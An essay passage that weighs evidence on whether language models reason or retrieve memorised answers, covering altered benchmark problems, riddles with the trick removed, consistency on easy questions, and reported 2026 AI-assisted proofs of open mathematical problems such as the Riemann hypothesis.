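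The idea that training only draws out existing abilities is also less clear when training has many stages. If a base model gets each of a solution's five steps right 5% of the time, it will complete all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. If training on easier problems first raises its success rate on each step to 80%, it will complete the whole solution about a third of the time. The base model could already do every step, but sampling from it would almost never have produced the full solution. Researchers at Nvidia reported in 2025 that longer reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve problems that its base model had failed on every attempt.

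Whether to call this a new ability is partly a choice of words. A student who could do each step of long division only occasionally, and never in the right order, has still learned something once they can divide. The retrieval view has a harder time explaining cases where the complete solution was not in the training text and the base model would almost never have produced it.

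## How models fare on altered puzzles and unsolved mathematics

In 2026, language models helped to solve several of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, whose solutions were not in any training text. In the same year, nine models from leading developers got about half of a set of very easy questions wrong, apparently because the questions looked like well-known riddles. People who think models retrieve what they have seen tend to cite these errors, while those who think models reason tend to cite the proofs.

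### Changing a familiar problem

Researchers alter published problems to find out whether a model worked out the answer or remembered it. Some alterations, such as new numbers or the random labels in disguised planning problems, leave the method unchanged, so a system that has the method should still succeed. Others barely change the wording but change the answer, so a remembered answer becomes wrong. Lower accuracy is evidence of retrieval only if the new version is no harder or more ambiguous than the old one. Giving people the same questions therefore helps, especially since people's answers also vary with a problem's subject matter.

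The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 school word problems into templates so that a program could fill in new names and numbers, and in some versions they added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted five and answered 185. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%, though by only 17.5 percentage points for the reasoning model o1-preview. In most school problems every number matters, and the models had apparently learned to use them all.

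More recent models do better on such tests, but many still lose accuracy. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in which they had replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A question about the capital of Australia, for example, might offer Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". A model can still answer correctly by recalling that the capital is Canberra, but it will choose Sydney if it picks the city most associated with Australia. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, depending on the model. Several models scored below chance, so they must have been drawn to the wrong options or have learned that "none" is rarely right, rather than simply guessing.

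Memorised questions probably don't explain all of this drop. Before the alteration, the models had done slightly better on a private set of exam questions than on a public benchmark, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were relying on memorised questions. But the alteration lowered their accuracy more on the public benchmark, so memorisation seems to explain some of the drop. Translating questions between English and Spanish made little difference, which rules out dependence on exact wording. Larger models were not reliably more robust, but recent models trained for reasoning lost much less accuracy than the others.

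### Riddles without a trick

In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday, and the listener has to explain how. The usual answer is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain, because three days after Friday is Monday. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles and gave all 60 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. They also gave 100 adults six questions each. The table shows how often each group was right and how often it answered with a trick or an unusual reading of the words.

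| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: used a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: used a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

Averaged over both kinds of question, models scored 67.9% and people 65.8%. The difference in how they reached these similar scores shows only in the altered versions. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

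Fascendini and colleagues tested whether memory was responsible by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them. When a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of retrieval, because a general tendency to look for tricks would not depend on whether the model had memorised that riddle.

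The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. People had unlimited time and wrote their answers on paper, while the models had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none ran in a mode that allows a long chain of thought first. Fascendini and colleagues also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but the models had probably been trained on most of the 30. People make similar mistakes on questions they know well. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

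Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal answer on most of the altered riddles and was right 91% of the time overall, even without a long chain of thought. Every other model treated more than a third of the altered riddles as trick questions. It would be useful to know how often the models still make this mistake with a long chain of thought.

Fascendini and colleagues anticipate the objection that looking for a trick is a sensible guess, because most questions written like riddles have one. They respond that the models still failed to check whether this question did. That seems right for these answers, but the answers show only that the models often don't check when they have to answer at once, not that they are unable to.

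### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models also sometimes fail at things they can usually do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 prompts arranged in families of four closely related ones. They chose questions that are easy to explain, straightforward for people, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on all four tries within a family.

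Small error rates explain most of that fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The same arithmetic fits the least consistent model in the main comparison, which was right at least once in 98.7% of families but right every time in only 18.6%. A model with an independent 66% chance on each try would be right at least once in 1 − 0.34⁴ ≈ 98.7% of families and every time in 0.66⁴ ≈ 19%. A model that completely lacked certain abilities would fail some families every time. These figures look more like the result of frequent slips, which matter a great deal to anyone who relies on the model but are weak evidence about whether it reasons.

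Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One question involves counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another involves naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Extra reasoning helped much less on such questions than on text questions, probably because a chain of thought can't recover a detail the model missed in the picture.

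Some visual errors resemble the mistakes with riddles. Fascendini and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who tested models on pictures that looked like famous optical illusions but were not illusions. In one picture, two lines differed in length, but models still labeled the difference an illusion.

### Three problems with no answer to retrieve

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

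According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model found the disproof in one shot. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI indicated that it relied on its own chain of thought, without Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. Outsiders can't confirm this, because the original chain isn't public. The mathematician Pagel (2026) explains in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that her colleagues had expected the conjecture to be true, so a system that leaned towards the most typical statement in its training text would have tried to prove it.

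The second result, the Unique Games Conjecture, concerns puzzles in which many items must each take one of a fixed set of colours. Each rule links two items, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one item and following the rules from there. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that when the best colouring breaks just a few rules, it is NP-hard even to distinguish the puzzle from one in which every colouring breaks nearly all of them. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.) If he is right, many practical optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately.

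OpenAI published a proof on 6 October, along with a version in Lean. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In her first reaction, quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Codes in such proofs represent each choice of colour as a long string of bits, so that a test can detect inconsistencies by reading only a few of them. Moshkovitz said that this one was neither the long code nor the short code. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and said that it had irrelevant citations and did not explain how its methods avoid known obstacles. She was writing on the night of the release, when hardly anyone had understood the proof, so her judgement that the code is new is more reliable than any early account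 of why it works.

The proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released that day, in which its model had solved an open problem or made progress on one. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the news coverage, notes that most of the results came from a single prompt. People contributed mainly by choosing the problems and, through an advisory group of mathematicians, recommending which results to release.

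The third result, on the Riemann hypothesis, involved much more human work. The hypothesis implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Adding up these chances for the numbers from 2 to a million predicts 78,627 primes, which is 129 more than the actual 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in predicting the number of primes up to any number n is never much larger than √n, apart from logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000,000, √n is 1,000.

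On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. He estimated that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, and nobody has read all of it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the checks that volunteers made over the following day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false one.

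Alpöge and Claude had worked together for months. Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the right full-scale setting for them, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, the psychologist Marcus (2026) concludes that current AI couldn't have produced the proof alone. That is plausible for this proof, but his point doesn't apply to the October results that came from single prompts.

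### Whether search did the work

A sceptic can say that the models only produced many guesses and something else picked out the good ones. Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell both told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software guides the model and checks its output. Search can also be very extensive. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow.

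Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, and at each step there are ten sensible ways to continue, only one of which leads to a proof. Someone who picks at random and checks only the finished proof would need about 10⁵⁰ attempts, which no number of agents could make. If a checker could identify the right step each time, 500 attempts would be enough. But Lean can only check whether a step follows from earlier ones, not whether it is useful, and from any starting point there are endlessly many valid steps that don't help. Something else has to choose the promising steps, and for the October results that was mostly the model.

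Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November, several AI results without Lean versions had needed retraction, but none with Lean versions had. (The title was ironic, but many readers thought he was belittling the models.) A model with a checker can therefore be reliable where the model alone is not, and a claim about what "AI" has proved should specify whether a checker was involved. The unit distance result is evidence about a model working alone, because the model apparently had no checker while it worked. Its training may well have rewarded checked answers, but no checker could have marked an answer to this problem in advance.

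Searching for a proof and needing others to check it don't disqualify a system from reasoning, since human mathematicians do both. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem, announced in 1993, had a gap that came to light when referees read it, and Wiles needed another year and a collaborator to repair it. More recently, Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. According to Torres, readers used AI models to find problems with it and reported them within hours of its release.

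The scale differs from human work, since no person could attempt 4,000 research problems. Trying many problems makes some success more likely, but it can't explain a success rate of 9% on problems that specialists had left open. Pagel makes a similar point about the agents, which she compares to a research team. They propose a strategy, divide the problem into smaller claims, try to prove each one, and abandon approaches that fail. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new result on a related problem, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the original request. A search that only filtered guesses for one goal would have produced nothing when it failed to reach that goal.

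### Whether the models only recombined known techniques

There is plenty of evidence for recombination. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an analogous problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds how many points there are of a certain kind by finding a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then

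N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

and a larger m gives a better bound. The difficulty is that finding repeated zeros involves differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Claude suggested using a chain of theta lifts, an existing operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. To study the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, so studying the primes up to a million would take 1,000 lifts in a row. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The operation and the argument it imitates were already known, but this use of the operation was new.

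Human mathematicians also recombine ideas at this level, and Alpöge's contribution was to combine two existing ideas. Sometimes several people find the same result at once because the necessary pieces have become available. Something similar may have happened in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on the same day that VP ≠ VNP, the conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. The two proofs are not identical, since Aaronson reports that Anthropic's establishes a larger minimum size for the circuits than OpenAI's.

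A defender of the retrieval view could say that the Riemann proof is still made of retrieved pieces, but the strength of that reply depends on how small the pieces can be. Every proof in Lean repeatedly applies a small number of basic rules of inference. If those rules count as pieces, all mathematics is recombination, and calling a proof recombination doesn't imply any limit on what a model can do. If the pieces have to be larger, such as known constructions, then Moshkovitz's judgement counts against the view, because she couldn't identify the new code with the established ones. Her judgement is one expert's first impression, and mathematicians may yet find a precedent. If they don't, the Unique Games proof is the best evidence so far that a model can invent a construction as well as combine old ones.

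### Whether a proof that nobody understands is empty

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object on different grounds. They don't dispute that formal proofs can be valid, but they argue that mathematicians have valued proofs for more than validity. A proof has normally contained ideas that people could understand, discuss and use elsewhere. Readers could also, in principle, check the proof themselves instead of taking anyone's word for the theorem. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code, so for now people have to trust the software.

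De Toffoli and Duede identify a real loss, but they also acknowledge that ordinary proofs have gaps and that mathematicians often rely on work outside their expertise. Some human achievements would fail a strict version of their standard. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, fills thousands of pages written by many mathematicians. The objection applies more strongly to the Riemann proof, because nobody has yet understood most of it, whereas somebody understood each part of the classification.

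This may change. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already worked through an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis. Alpöge expects the full proof to become much simpler, while Aaronson thinks mathematicians will need years to reconstruct its ideas. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) says that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable, but that he wouldn't consider the work finished until he understood why it is true.

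A proof that no person can follow might come from a brilliant general procedure or from a vast store of half-remembered techniques, so its obscurity is poor evidence about how the model found it. A readable proof doesn't necessarily record that process either. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem could still be right, but the written proof wouldn't show readers the argument that Lean checked.

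### Which claims about patterns survive

The mathematical results refute the claim that a system trained to predict text can't solve a truly new problem. They also refute the idea that models only stitch together passages they have seen, because no passage contained these solutions. Human guidance can't account for all of these results, because many of the October ones came from a single prompt.

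These proofs don't refute every claim about mechanism, and nobody has published an analysis of the circuits that produced any of them. Nobody can calculate the coverage, in Chang and colleagues' sense, of a chatbot's training text, so nobody can prove that the Unique Games proof lies outside it. The proofs are also consistent with a weaker form of Kambhampati's hypothesis that reasoning models stitch together learned solution steps. But if learned steps can be combined to prove a conjecture that specialists had failed to prove for decades, the hypothesis does little to predict what models will fail to do. It would be more informative if it predicted where the inference horizon lies for a given model and kind of problem.

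The altered puzzles support the more modest claim that a familiar question can bias a model towards a familiar answer. This would explain how one model can fail a riddle that has no trick while another settles a famous conjecture. In the riddle, a memorised answer competes with the right one, but an open problem has no memorised solution. The unit distance problem did have an expected answer, but the model reached a different one, perhaps because it could write a long chain of thought, which the models in the riddle experiment could not do.
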